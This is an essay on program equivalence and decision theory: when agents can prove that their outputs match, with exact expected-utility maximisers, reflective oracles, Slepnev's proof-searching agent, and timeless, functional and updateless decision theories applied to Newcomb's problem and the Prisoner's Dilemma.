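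One combination of inputs on which two circuits disagree proves that they are not equivalent, and anyone can check it quickly. *NP* is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. *coNP* is the class of questions whose "no" answers have such evidence, so "Are these circuits equivalent?" belongs to it.

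*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, states that deciding whether even a two-layer circuit ever returns "true" is NP-complete. Deciding whether the circuit is equivalent to "false" is therefore coNP-complete, so a fast method for this one question would yield a fast method for every question in coNP. It would also prove that P = NP, where P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. Whether P = NP was still an open problem in late November 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, and that even a proof that P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

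Many researchers had suspected that a stronger claim, the exponential-time hypothesis, was true. It implied that for circuits like the one above, with at most three inputs in each OR, the worst-case time grows like 2 to the power of a fixed fraction of *n*, the number of inputs. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new method replaces the fixed fraction with a constant times log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, its value is about 1.06 for 300 inputs and doesn't fall to one half until *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶. The result therefore affects what theorists believe about the problem much more than what an agent could check.

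Some true equivalences may also have no short proof. A circuit is equivalent to "true" if it returns "true" on every input, and logicians call a formula of this kind a *tautology*. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) notes that some proof system gives every tautology a proof of polynomial length if and only if NP = coNP. If the two classes differ, no proof system gives the agent short proofs of all true circuit equivalences, although each has a proof.

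### Worst cases and particular opponents

These results still allow agents to prove that their outputs match in particular cases. Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a method that is right about every program, whereas an agent has to deal with one opponent on one input. If both computations halt and their outputs are equal, a proof exists. The agent can also use a method that sometimes gives up, such as searching for a proof in a sound system up to a time limit and reporting "don't know" if it finds none. Such a method always halts and is never wrong when it reports a match, but it will miss some matches.

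The programs in the undecidability proofs are also peculiar, because each runs or simulates an arbitrary computation M. A designer who wants an agent to be easy to analyse can leave such things out. Consider two rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where *q* is again the probability of a match and R, S, T and P are the payoffs:

- return C if *q*R + (1 − *q*)S > *q*P + (1 − *q*)T, otherwise D
- return C if *q*(R − S − P + T) > T − S, otherwise D

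A few lines of algebra show that the rules agree for all real values of *q* and the payoffs. A machine could prove this without being given the algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alfred Tarski found a method for deciding any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the ordinary vocabulary of logic. No such method exists for whole numbers with both addition and multiplication. The agent would still have to prove that each program computes its formula exactly, which may be false because computers round numbers.

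Some restrictions on computations make it easy to test whether their outputs match, but not to prove that they do. If a circuit only adds and multiplies numbers, it computes a polynomial, and Computational Complexity notes that a fast randomised test can tell whether that polynomial is zero. To compare two circuits, the agent applies this test to their difference by picking random inputs and checking whether the outputs agree. For example, if (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*) and *x*² − *y*² were different polynomials, values of *x* and *y* picked at random from a pool of a million numbers would give equal outputs at most two times in a million. The agent can repeat the test until the chance of missing a difference is negligible, which may be enough in practice but isn't a proof.

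An opponent's designer could also supply the proof. The agent would then only have to check it, which takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length. If the designer supplied no proof, the agent could treat the outputs as not proved equal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer who wants cooperation has a reason to supply a proof, because an agent that has none may defect.

Work by Duclaux and colleagues suggests that choosing the programs carefully helps but does not remove every difficulty. They studied a finite set of programs designed for this kind of analysis and verified each outcome they report in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Some outcomes depend on the unknown length of the shortest proof of a certain statement, and for these they could prove only that dependence.

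The reply is weakest when nobody built the opponent to be understood, as with deliberately obscured code or a large neural network. Even if such an opponent halts, so that undecidability isn't the obstacle, the agent may have no proof of a match that is short enough to find in time. A predictor in Newcomb's problem gains nothing from the agent's choice, so its builder has no particular reason to provide a short proof.

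## Why exact maximisers could prove that they agree

Two correct sorting programs given the same list return the same result because the list has only one sorted arrangement. Similarly, an exact expected-utility maximiser is specified to return an option with the highest expected utility, without approximation errors, and to break ties by a fixed rule. If two such agents face the same problem and use the same tie-breaking rule, only one answer is correct, so an agent can prove that both return it without knowing what it is.

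### One specification for both agents

Let A() and B() be programs that each choose from a finite list of options. The proof needs six premises:

1. Both agents have the same options.
2. They assign the same probabilities to the possible outcomes of each option.
3. They assign the same utilities to those outcomes once we swap the players' labels, so that "my payoff" for one agent corresponds to "my payoff" for the other.
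4. They evaluate an option by the same rule, such as the causal or the evidential one.
5. Each program halts and returns an option with the highest expected utility.
6. If several options are equally good, each program returns the one that comes first in the same fixed order.

By premises 1 to 4, every option has the same expected utility for A as for B, so the same options are best for both. By premises 5 and 6, each program returns the first of these options in the fixed order. Only one option can come first, so A() = B().

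For example, suppose two navigation programs choose between a north road and a south road. The north road takes 60 minutes, or 180 if it snows, and the south road always takes 100. Both programs put the chance of snow at 30% and minimise the expected time. One adds up the outcomes one by one, and the other uses the formula 60 + 120*p*, where *p* is the chance of snow. Someone who has proved that both programs meet the specification can conclude, without calculating the north road's average time of 96 minutes, that they choose the same road. The last step of the proof would be the same length with a million roads.

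Parts of this argument are old. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) describes a "mirror principle" that people in the same decision situation act in the same way, which he traces to Davis (1977) and Sorensen (1985). According to *Modern and postmodern challenges to game theory* (2017), game theorists can treat rational players as "identical computers running the same software" on the same information. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) lists economists' assumptions about a rational decision maker, including unlimited ability to calculate and no mistakes. Rubinstein also assumes, for simplicity, that no two options are equally good. The six premises, and the proof from them for programs with different code, are reconstructed from these parts.

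The economist Ken Binmore objected to players simply assuming that their opponents reason as they do. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares such a player to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would have won if the others had played correctly. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that has proved premise 5 from its opponent's code, but an agent that can't prove the premise isn't justified in drawing the conclusion, no matter how rational it believes its opponent to be.

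### What happens when a premise fails

*Private observations* can give the agents different probabilities. Suppose one navigation program receives a late forecast that raises the chance of snow to 40%. The north road now takes 108 minutes on average, so this program chooses the south road while the other still chooses the north. We can still prove that the programs would choose the same road given the same forecast, but that is functional equivalence, which doesn't guarantee the same output when their inputs differ. Even agents that start with the same beliefs can end up with different probabilities in this way. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models cooperation between distant agents who share one prior, which each then updates on their own values and circumstances.

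*Utilities* don't have to be equal number for number. Multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, so one agent can count in dollars and the other in cents. Swapping the players' labels is a bigger complication. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating means the same thing for both players, so the swap leaves C as C and D as D. Rubinstein discusses a game called the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players get nothing unless they choose the same option:

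| | Player 2 returns *a* | Player 2 returns *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 returns *a* | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 returns *b* | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

(The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.) The players face the same problem only if we match player 1's *a* with player 2's *b*, since each is that player's favourite. Two agents that meet the same specification will then either both choose their favourite or both choose the other option. Either way, one returns *a* and the other returns *b*, so each gets 0. The six premises still yield a proof, but it shows that the outputs are different.

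In many games, no relabelling makes the players' problems the same. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrational reasoning to such games by ruling out any outcome that rational players would not bring about if they foresaw it. For instance, a player who foresees being the only one to cooperate would not cooperate. This narrows the possible outcomes but does not prove that any two outputs are equal.

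Ties make the sixth premise necessary. If the chance of snow is exactly one third, both roads take 100 minutes on average, so one program can choose the north road and the other the south even though both maximise exactly. A rule to choose the option listed first doesn't help if the programs list the roads in different orders. The order has to depend on what the options are. This fits another of Rubinstein's assumptions, that describing the options in a logically equivalent way doesn't change a rational choice.

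*Randomisation* can make the outputs differ, just as a private observation can, because the result of a coin toss is part of the input. If each program settles a tie with its own fair coin, they match half the time. If each independently chooses the north road with probability 0.9, they match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Programs that read the same toss always match. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (2013) studies symmetric games in which the players' choices are independent once some hidden variable is fixed, with the same probabilities for each player. The hidden variable can make their choices correlated, but their outputs can still differ.

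*Different search limits* matter only if they stop one of the agents from finishing. If a road network has 500 routes, two programs that can examine up to 1,000 and 10,000 routes respectively will both find the best one. If it has 5,000 routes, the program with the lower limit may miss the best one. Equal limits don't solve this, because two programs that each examine 1,000 of the 5,000 routes may examine different ones. The agent therefore has to prove that both searches finish.

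### How much error an agreement can survive

Agents that estimate expected utilities can still be certain to agree if one option is far enough ahead. Suppose that every estimate is within ε of the true value, that *x* is the best option and that *y* is any other. If *x* leads *y* by more than 2ε, then

estimate of *x* ≥ EU(*x*) − ε > EU(*y*) + ε ≥ estimate of *y*.

Both agents therefore choose *x*, whatever errors they make within the limit. If the lead is smaller than 2ε, such errors can reverse the order for one agent but not the other.

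With a 30% chance of snow, the north road is faster by 4 minutes on average. If the estimates are never off by more than 1.5 minutes, agreement is certain, because 4 is more than 2 × 1.5. The estimate for the north road is at most 97.5 minutes and the estimate for the south road at least 98.5. If the estimates can be off by 3 minutes, 4 is less than 2 × 3, and the programs may disagree:

| | True average | A's estimate | B's estimate |
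|---|---|---|---|
| North road | 96 | 97 | 98.5 |
| South road | 100 | 101 | 98 |
| Choice | North | North | South |

Identical copies agree even on rough estimates, because they make the same errors, and an agent can prove this by comparing their source code. Exactness matters when the agents use different methods. Different methods can make different errors, but if both are exact they reach the same values.

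An approximate agent also finds it harder to prove the match without learning its own choice. If one option leads by more than 4ε in the agent's own estimates, its true lead is more than 2ε, so the other agent will choose it too. But by then the agent knows which option it will choose. Occasionally it can prove that some option has a large enough lead without finding out which one. For instance, if all the expected utilities are different whole numbers, the best option leads by at least 1, so both agents will choose it as long as their errors are below one half.

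For an agent acting alone, small errors hardly matter. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, remark that working out whether two actions have exactly the same value seems a waste of resources, since we usually don't mind a slightly worse action. They define an *ε-optimal* agent as one whose expected result is always within ε of the best possible. Several actions may meet that standard, so two ε-optimal agents can return different outputs.

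### Comparing real numbers exactly

If an agent has finitely many possible outcomes, and all their probabilities and utilities are fractions, every expected utility is also a fraction, and a program can compare any two of them exactly. Comparison is harder when the agent can only approximate the real numbers involved. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives the usual definition of a *computable* real number: some program takes any whole number *n* and returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the real number.

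No program can decide for every pair of computable real numbers whether they are equal. Let M be any computation, and let *r* be 2⁻ᵗ if M halts at step *t* and 0 if M never halts. To approximate *r* to within 2⁻ⁿ, we run M for *n* steps. If M halts at step *t* within those *n* steps, we return 2⁻ᵗ, and otherwise we return 0. So *r* is computable, but it equals 0 exactly when M runs forever. Suppose an exact maximiser must choose between a gamble with an expected utility of *r* and a safe option worth 0, and takes the safe option in a tie. It takes the gamble exactly when M halts, so an agent that always chose correctly in such cases would solve the halting problem.

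No program can always choose the better of two options, even if it may break ties arbitrarily. Suppose CHOOSE is a program that always halts and returns the better option whenever there is one. Let D be a program that has CHOOSE pick between "left" and "right", then returns 0 if it picks "left" and 1 if it picks "right". "Right" is worth 0. "Left" is worth 2⁻ᵗ if D halts at step *t* and returns 1, −2⁻ᵗ if D halts at step *t* and returns 0, and 0 if D never halts. If CHOOSE picks "left", D returns 0, so "left" is worth less than 0. If CHOOSE picks "right", D returns 1, so "left" is worth more than 0. CHOOSE picks the worse option in both cases, so it can't exist. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) also proves that no Turing machine can calculate the optimum for certain optimisation problems.

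The only obstacle is that the agent cannot rule out a tie. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proves that a program can compare two computable real numbers if it knows that they differ, and can find the best of finitely many options if no two are equally good. The program approximates the values more and more closely until it can tell them apart, which never happens if they are equal.

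Leike and Hutter study how much harder it is to compute an exactly optimal choice than an ε-optimal one. If an agent knows the rules of its environment and those rules are computable, a program can calculate an ε-optimal choice. For the exactly optimal choice with a fixed tie rule, they prove only that it is *limit computable*. This means that a program can keep producing answers that eventually settle on the right one, although nobody may be able to tell when they have settled.

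These results limit the problems on which an agent can satisfy premise 5. The proof that A() = B() still holds for agents that do satisfy it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoffs are whole numbers, the comparison is easy once the agent has the probabilities.

### When each expected utility depends on the other agent's choice

In a game, A's expected utility from cooperating depends on the probability A assigns to B cooperating, and B's depends on the probability B assigns to A cooperating. We could try to avoid these probabilities by specifying that each agent returns a best reply to the other's actual output, but there may be no pair of outputs that meets this specification, or several.

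*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses Matching Pennies to show that there may be no pair of outputs that meets the specification. Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. Whatever the two outputs are, the loser would have done better to return the other one. Spohn discusses Hawk and Dove, in which two doves get 6 each, two hawks get 0 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 7 while the dove gets 2. The best reply to a dove is a hawk and the best reply to a hawk is a dove, so any two agents that meet the specification return different outputs, even though the game is symmetric.

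The agent can instead prove equality first and use it afterwards. Let V be a procedure that takes a game, described from the player's point of view, and returns a value for each option. Suppose A and B both run V on the same description and return the option with the highest value, breaking ties by the same rule. If V halts, then A() = B() whatever values V returns. The proof treats those values as unknown symbols, just as a proof that two recursive programs are equal treats their inner calls.

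V can then use the fact that A() = B() to assign 3 to C and 1 to D in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The equality follows from what the programs do with V's values, whatever those values are, so the reasoning isn't circular. If A and B use different versions of V, the agent also has to prove that both versions return the same values. That includes proving that either both versions find the equality or neither does, which is harder if they search for proofs in different ways.

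The division into two steps is a reconstruction, but the second step is Hofstadter's superrational reasoning, which *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (2017) describes as maximising over the diagonal cells of the payoff table. (Treutlein notes that some variants of causal decision theory also recommend cooperation between identical programs.)

Two exact causal maximisers can also prove that they agree, but both defect. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting yields 1 + *p* more than cooperating, where *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates. Because this difference is at least 1, both return D even if they have different values for *p* and their payoff estimates are off by anything less than one half. Each gets 1, so exact maximisation alone does not bring about cooperation. An agent that proves the match this way also learns both outputs.

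A theory that permits cooperation may not require it. Spohn proposes *dependency equilibria*, which are joint probability distributions over the players' actions in which every action a player might take maximises that player's expected utility, conditional on taking it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and infinitely many mixtures are all dependency equilibria, so the rule "play your part in a dependency equilibrium" doesn't guarantee equal outputs. Adding the rule "choose the equilibrium that is best for both players" selects mutual cooperation, since no other dependency equilibrium in this game gives either player more. In the Battle of the Sexes, the added rule selects nothing, because the players prefer different equilibria.

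### Whether perfectly rational machines can exist

A proof about exact maximisers is of little use if no such machines exist. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, considered Turing machines that receive each other's code before they play. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he observes that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game itself. He concludes that perfect rationality in this sense is unattainable.

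Rubinstein, who draws on Binmore and on a 1990 paper by Luca Anderlini, shows that whether a machine can be perfectly rational depends on the game. He gives each player a default action in case their machine never halts. If one action is best whatever the opponent does, as defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a machine that always takes it is perfectly rational. In the Battle of the Sexes with *b* as both players' default, a rational machine can simulate its opponent and copy whatever it returns. If the opponent never halts, neither does the simulation, so both players take the default, and *b* is the best reply to *b*.

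No such machine exists for player 1 in the following game, again with *b* as the default for both:

| | Player 2 returns *a* | Player 2 returns *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 returns *a* | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 returns *b* | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 returns *c* | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Player 1's best reply to *a* is *a*, and the best reply to *b* is *c*. Suppose player 2's machine simulates player 1's, and returns *b* if the simulation returns *a*, and *a* if the simulation returns *c*. Either way, player 1 fails to play its best reply. If player 1's machine never halts, player 1 takes the default *b*, which is always worse than *a*.

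Player 2's machine defeats player 1's by playing badly. When player 1 returns *a*, player 2 returns *b* and gets 2, although returning *a* would get it 3. An exact maximiser would not do this, which suggests limiting the opponents to rational ones. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, proves that two agents using algorithms can act rationally if they play only a natural subset of solvable games against opponents whose algorithms are also rational. Their choices then form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Rational play is also possible for other ranges of games and opponents, but each range needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. Barasz and colleagues take Anderlini's and Canning's results together to show that no machine is optimal against every opponent whose code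 it can read.

Similar limits apply outside one-shot games. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proves that in many repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply. Leike and Hutter use a related construction to show that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over a very wide class of possible environments, is not computable. If it were, an environment could simulate AIXI, give it no reward for as long as it followed its own policy, and give it the full reward forever after it deviated. AIXI would eventually learn that it was receiving no reward and that deviating might bring some, so its policy could not have been optimal.

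These theorems rule out machines that are rational against every opponent or in every environment, but an agent needs only two machines that maximise exactly in one game to prove that A() = B(). Rubinstein doubts that the best reason to study bounded rationality is that no machine is universally rational. He finds ordinary limits on time, size and the ability to calculate more interesting.

### Reflective oracles

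An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that an oracle for the halting problem would not make exact maximisers possible in games, because a machine with such an oracle can predict ordinary programs but cannot, in general, predict another machine with the same oracle. So they introduce a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that use that same oracle. Each query specifies a machine M and a probability *p*, and the oracle answers whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

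The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M will return 1 with a probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But if it answers "yes" half the time, M returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can answer every such question consistently.

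They then build an exact causal maximiser that needs to ask the oracle only one question. Let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the utilities of actions 0 and 1, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine E that works out what would happen after each action and returns 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2. Averaged over the possible outcomes, this probability is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore asks the oracle whether E's overall probability of returning 1 is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. For example, if $100 is scaled to 1, action 0 yields $20 and action 1 yields $15, then E returns 1 with probability 0.475 and the agent takes action 0. E can model an environment that contains other agents using the same oracle, so this construction also works in games.

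Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect. In Hawk and Dove, however, some oracles lead one agent to return "hawk" and the other "dove". Both maximise exactly, but they have different, correct beliefs about each other, so premise 2 fails. If the two agents make the same query to the oracle, each returns "dove" with probability 2/3. The oracle answers each query independently, so their outputs match with probability only 5/9.

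Reflective oracles make exact maximisers possible by giving up the fixed rule for breaking ties. At the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, the players are indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle has to randomise because a fixed rule would make both choices predictable and give one player a reason to switch. An agent can use the equality proof only in games where the oracle's answers leave no ties and the players have the same beliefs about each other, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

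More recent work uses reflective oracles for agents that learn about one another. Such an agent needs a *grain of truth*, meaning that its initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others follow. This is difficult if the others are also choosing the best strategy given their beliefs about it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for every reasonable set of beliefs over the class. Players with such beliefs who repeat a known game forever converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies reflective oracles, and a new variant called a reflective universal inductor, to agents that must also predict their own behavior.

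Kusum (2026) studies prediction alone. With an ordinary oracle, the best predictor for a class of processes needs more computing power than the processes themselves, and this remains true with a stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts, so other members of the class can use its forecasts. Kusum also constructs a best predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every process in the class.

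The agents in this work learn to predict one another over many rounds, whereas an agent in a one-shot game has to prove the match before it makes its only choice. A real program also has no reflective oracle and can only approximate one. Wyeth and colleagues show that their strategies are limit computable, so a program can get arbitrarily close to them, but it may be unable to determine how close it is. A program that stops after some number of steps is an approximate agent with an unknown ε, so it cannot check whether the best option leads by more than 2ε.

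## From a proof of equality to a choice

An agent that has proved A() = B() still has to use the proof to choose an action. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a procedure for this that fits in a few lines of code. Slepnev writes the decision problem as a program, world(), which takes no input and returns a utility. world() calls another program, agent(), which returns a number that stands for an action. The agent can read the source code of both programs, and its task is to make the utility returned by world() as high as possible.

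### Slepnev's algorithm

```
agent():
    go through every proof of length up to N
    whenever one proves "agent() = a implies world() = u", record (a, u)
    return the action a from the recorded pair with the largest u
```

"Implies" has its ordinary logical meaning, so "p implies q" is false only if p is true and q is false. The search always ends, because there are finitely many proofs of length up to N. The agent never runs world() or itself, so it avoids the endless loop that occurs when two programs simulate each other.

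Here is Newcomb's problem, where 1 stands for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both:

```
world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    extra = 1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

Suppose agent() = 1. Both conditions in world() are then false, so opaque is 1,000,000, extra is 0, and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, opaque is 0 and extra is 1,000, so world() returns 1,000. Neither proof depends on how agent() works. The agent records (1, 1,000,000) and (2, 1,000), and returns 1.

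Since agent() returns 1, the premise "agent() = 2" in one of these theorems is false, and world() never returns 1,000. But by returning 1, the agent makes the other theorem's premise true, so it gets the million.

It may seem that an agent could prove anything it liked from a false premise. A comment on Slepnev's post explains why it doesn't happen here. Suppose the agent could prove two different utilities for taking both boxes. It could then prove that "agent() = 2" leads to a contradiction, and therefore to any utility at all, such as 2,000,000. It would record that utility and return 2. But "agent() = 2" would then be true, and a sound system cannot derive a contradiction from a true statement. So the agent finds at most one utility for each action, provided that N leaves room for the slightly longer proof. (That one utility can still be misleading if it comes from a spurious proof about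 an action the agent does not take.)

Another commenter objected that going through every proof would be too slow even for this toy version of Newcomb's problem. Slepnev agreed, and suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory, instead of searching for them.

A much simpler agent would do just as well on this problem. It could replace every call to agent() with 1 and run world(), then do the same with 2, and return whichever number gave the better result. The two agents perform differently once the predictor is a different program.

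### When the predictor is a different program

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov changes one call:

```
world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    extra = 1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The agent can work out what follows from taking both boxes like this:

1. agent() = 2 (supposition)
2. extra = 1,000 (from line 1 and the code of world2)
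3. agent2() = agent() (proved separately)
4. agent2() = 2 (from lines 1 and 3)
5. opaque = 0 (from line 4 and the code)
6. world2() = 1,000 (from lines 2 and 5)

Line 3 is the only one for which the agent has to examine its own code and the predictor's. Without it, the agent can still narrow down the result, but cannot prove a single utility for either action:

| | Provable without line 3 | Provable with line 3 |
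|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 or 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 or 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

If the agent lacks line 3, Slepnev's algorithm has nothing to compare. When asked what the agent should do if it finds no proofs, Slepnev suggested a random action or a default. An agent that instead gives some fixed probability *p* to the box being full values taking one box at 1,000,000*p* and taking two at 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so it takes both. Line 3 changes the recommendation to taking one box.

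The simpler agent never reaches this step. It replaces agent() with 1 and then with 2, but leaves agent2() as it is. Whatever agent2() returns, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one.

A proof-searching agent also takes both boxes if it can work out the prediction within its search limit. If it proves that agent2() = 1, meaning that the prediction is one box, it can prove that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, which is more than the 1,000,000 for taking one. It then takes both, and the prediction is wrong. So if the agent can work out the prediction in advance, the predictor is right only if it predicts two boxes.

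Nesov calls the agent's influence on agent2() *ambient control*, because the agent isn't told where in the world its decision has effects and has to infer this. A third version of the problem, world3(action), receives the agent's action as an input. This suggests that the action affects the outcome only through that input, when the matching prediction matters just as much. Nesov recommends putting the call to agent() back into the code, forgetting where it was, and looking for every dependence from scratch. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov goes further and has the world program call agent1() and agent2(), while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). The world program then never calls agent3(), but if the agent can prove that agent1() and agent2() both return the same output as agent3(), it chooses exactly as before.

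"Control" is an odd word here, since world2() has no inputs and its output is fixed. But the agent doesn't know the output, and its choice determines whether "agent() = 1" is true. Nesov uses the term *moral argument* for a pair of theorems like those in the right-hand column of the table, because proving them justifies taking an action.

Under this account, what an agent controls depends on what it can prove. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that an agent with limited resources may be able to prove a fact about one program but not about another that always returns the same output. Nesov replied that the way a program defines its output matters. If the shortest proof of agent2() = agent() has 5,000 lines, an agent that searches only proofs of up to 1,000 lines misses its influence on the prediction, even if the prediction matches its choice.

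### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a rewritten opponent

The same procedure works in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the agent can prove that its opponent's output equals its own. Let game() return the agent's payoff when the agent returns agent() and the opponent returns other():

| | Provable without other() = agent() | Provable with other() = agent() |
|---|---|---|
| Return C | 0 or 3 | 3 |
| Return D | 1 or 5 | 1 |

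With the equality, the agent records (C, 3) and (D, 1), and cooperates.

Suppose other() is a translation of agent() into another programming language, and it goes through the candidate proofs in a different order. It looks for proofs of the same statements, "agent() = a implies game() = u", up to the same length N, and breaks ties by the same rule. The search order doesn't affect which pairs a program has recorded by the end, so both programs record the same pairs and return the same action. This argument doesn't require working out what the pairs are, and it is hardly any longer for a large N than for a small one. An agent with a large enough N will therefore find it, and both programs will cooperate and get 3 each.

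The match is much harder to prove if each program searches for proofs about its own payoff and the payoffs differ. Suppose mutual cooperation pays one player 3 and the other 4. Both still prefer it to mutual defection, which would be enough for the exact maximisers discussed earlier. But a proof-searching agent acts on whatever proofs it finds, and the two agents are now trying to prove different statements. Slepnev wrote in the comments that even a slight asymmetry "breaks everything".

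One commenter tried to repair this by arguing that if a short proof of the match exists, both agents will find it, see that cooperation is better, and cooperate. Slepnev replied that the agents cannot prove the last step. To prove that it will cooperate, an agent has to prove that it won't also find a proof of something like "if I defect, I get 42". That would mean proving its own formal system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A program that Slepnev posted under the name Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*, avoids this problem because it cooperates as soon as it proves that the two outputs match, without comparing payoffs.

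Slepnev also had a more general reason for doubt. If one procedure for maximising utility worked in every game, it would pick out a single correct answer to every bargaining problem, and the literature on bargaining gives little hope that such an answer exists. Newcomb's problem is easier because the predictor responds only to what the agent returns, whereas the opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also trying to reason about the agent's reasoning.

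### Timeless, functional and updateless decision theory

Slepnev's algorithm formalises Nesov's idea of ambient control. That idea builds on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which builds on Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Functional decision theory came later. All these theories use the fact that two computations return the same output, but they differ in how the agent comes to know it.

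In timeless decision theory, the fact that two computations return the same output is already in the agent's picture of the problem. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) starts from the diagrams causal theorists use and adds nodes for the outputs of computations, like the node Altair uses for two calculators. Yudkowsky defends these nodes with a betting example. Suppose you know that 678 × 987 is either 669,186 or 669,168, and that a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are working it out. You might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, or for one that wins $10 if the other calculator shows 669,168. But you wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen. This is true even after you have inspected both machines completely, so the diagram needs the extra node.

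Two computations may share a node if they satisfy output equality, meaning that each possible output of one implies the same output of the other. If output equality only probably holds, Yudkowsky adds a variable that determines whether the two are connected. The agent then calculates the expected utility of each value the shared node could take and returns the value with the highest. Someone has to draw the diagram before the agent can do this. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how to assign probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations, and says that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now.

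Functional decision theory replaces the shared node with a shared function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) says that different implementations of one mathematical function give identical results for logical reasons, and that the agent should hold those results identical even when it imagines making a different choice. The theory therefore needs a way to tell when two physical systems implement the same function, and the paper lists a notion of similarity among the things still missing.

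*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* includes an example by the philosopher William MacAskill that shows why this is difficult. In the example, a calculator from a foreign country is just like ours, except that it puts a minus sign in front of every number we would write without one and omits the sign where we would include it. Whether it runs the same algorithm as our calculators seems to depend on what the sign means in that country.

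A proof-searching agent doesn't have to answer this. It can prove that one display always shows the negative of the other, and use that fact directly. If it can prove that its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma always returns the opposite of its own output, it can derive a payoff of 0 for C and 5 for D, so it defects. The agent has to consider similarity only when it can't prove any exact relation.

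*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) allows for relations between the outputs of different programs in updateless decision theory. The agent has source code S and asks what would follow if S returned Y on its current input. Any program that calls S on that input would receive Y. A program that calls a different subroutine S′ would also be affected if S′ always returns the same output as S, agrees with S on only some inputs, or even returns just the first bit of S's output.

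The agent can't work out all of these consequences, so Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates them. For each output Y, the subroutine assigns a probability P_Y(E) to every possible history E of the programs the agent cares about. The agent returns the Y that maximizes the sum of P_Y(E) × U(E) over all histories, where U(E) is the utility of history E. P_Y contains everything the agent knows about which computations return the same output, but Dai doesn't specify how the subroutine works.

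Slepnev's algorithm replaces the module with a search for proofs. This makes the algorithm fully specified, but the agent can no longer act on a match that it merely thinks likely. The agent can still handle a known rate of error. If the prediction in world() copies the agent's output 99% of the time, world() can return the average utility, and the agent can prove that one box yields 990,000 and two boxes 11,000. It can't prove these values if it is 99% confident that agent2() = agent() but has no proof of the match.

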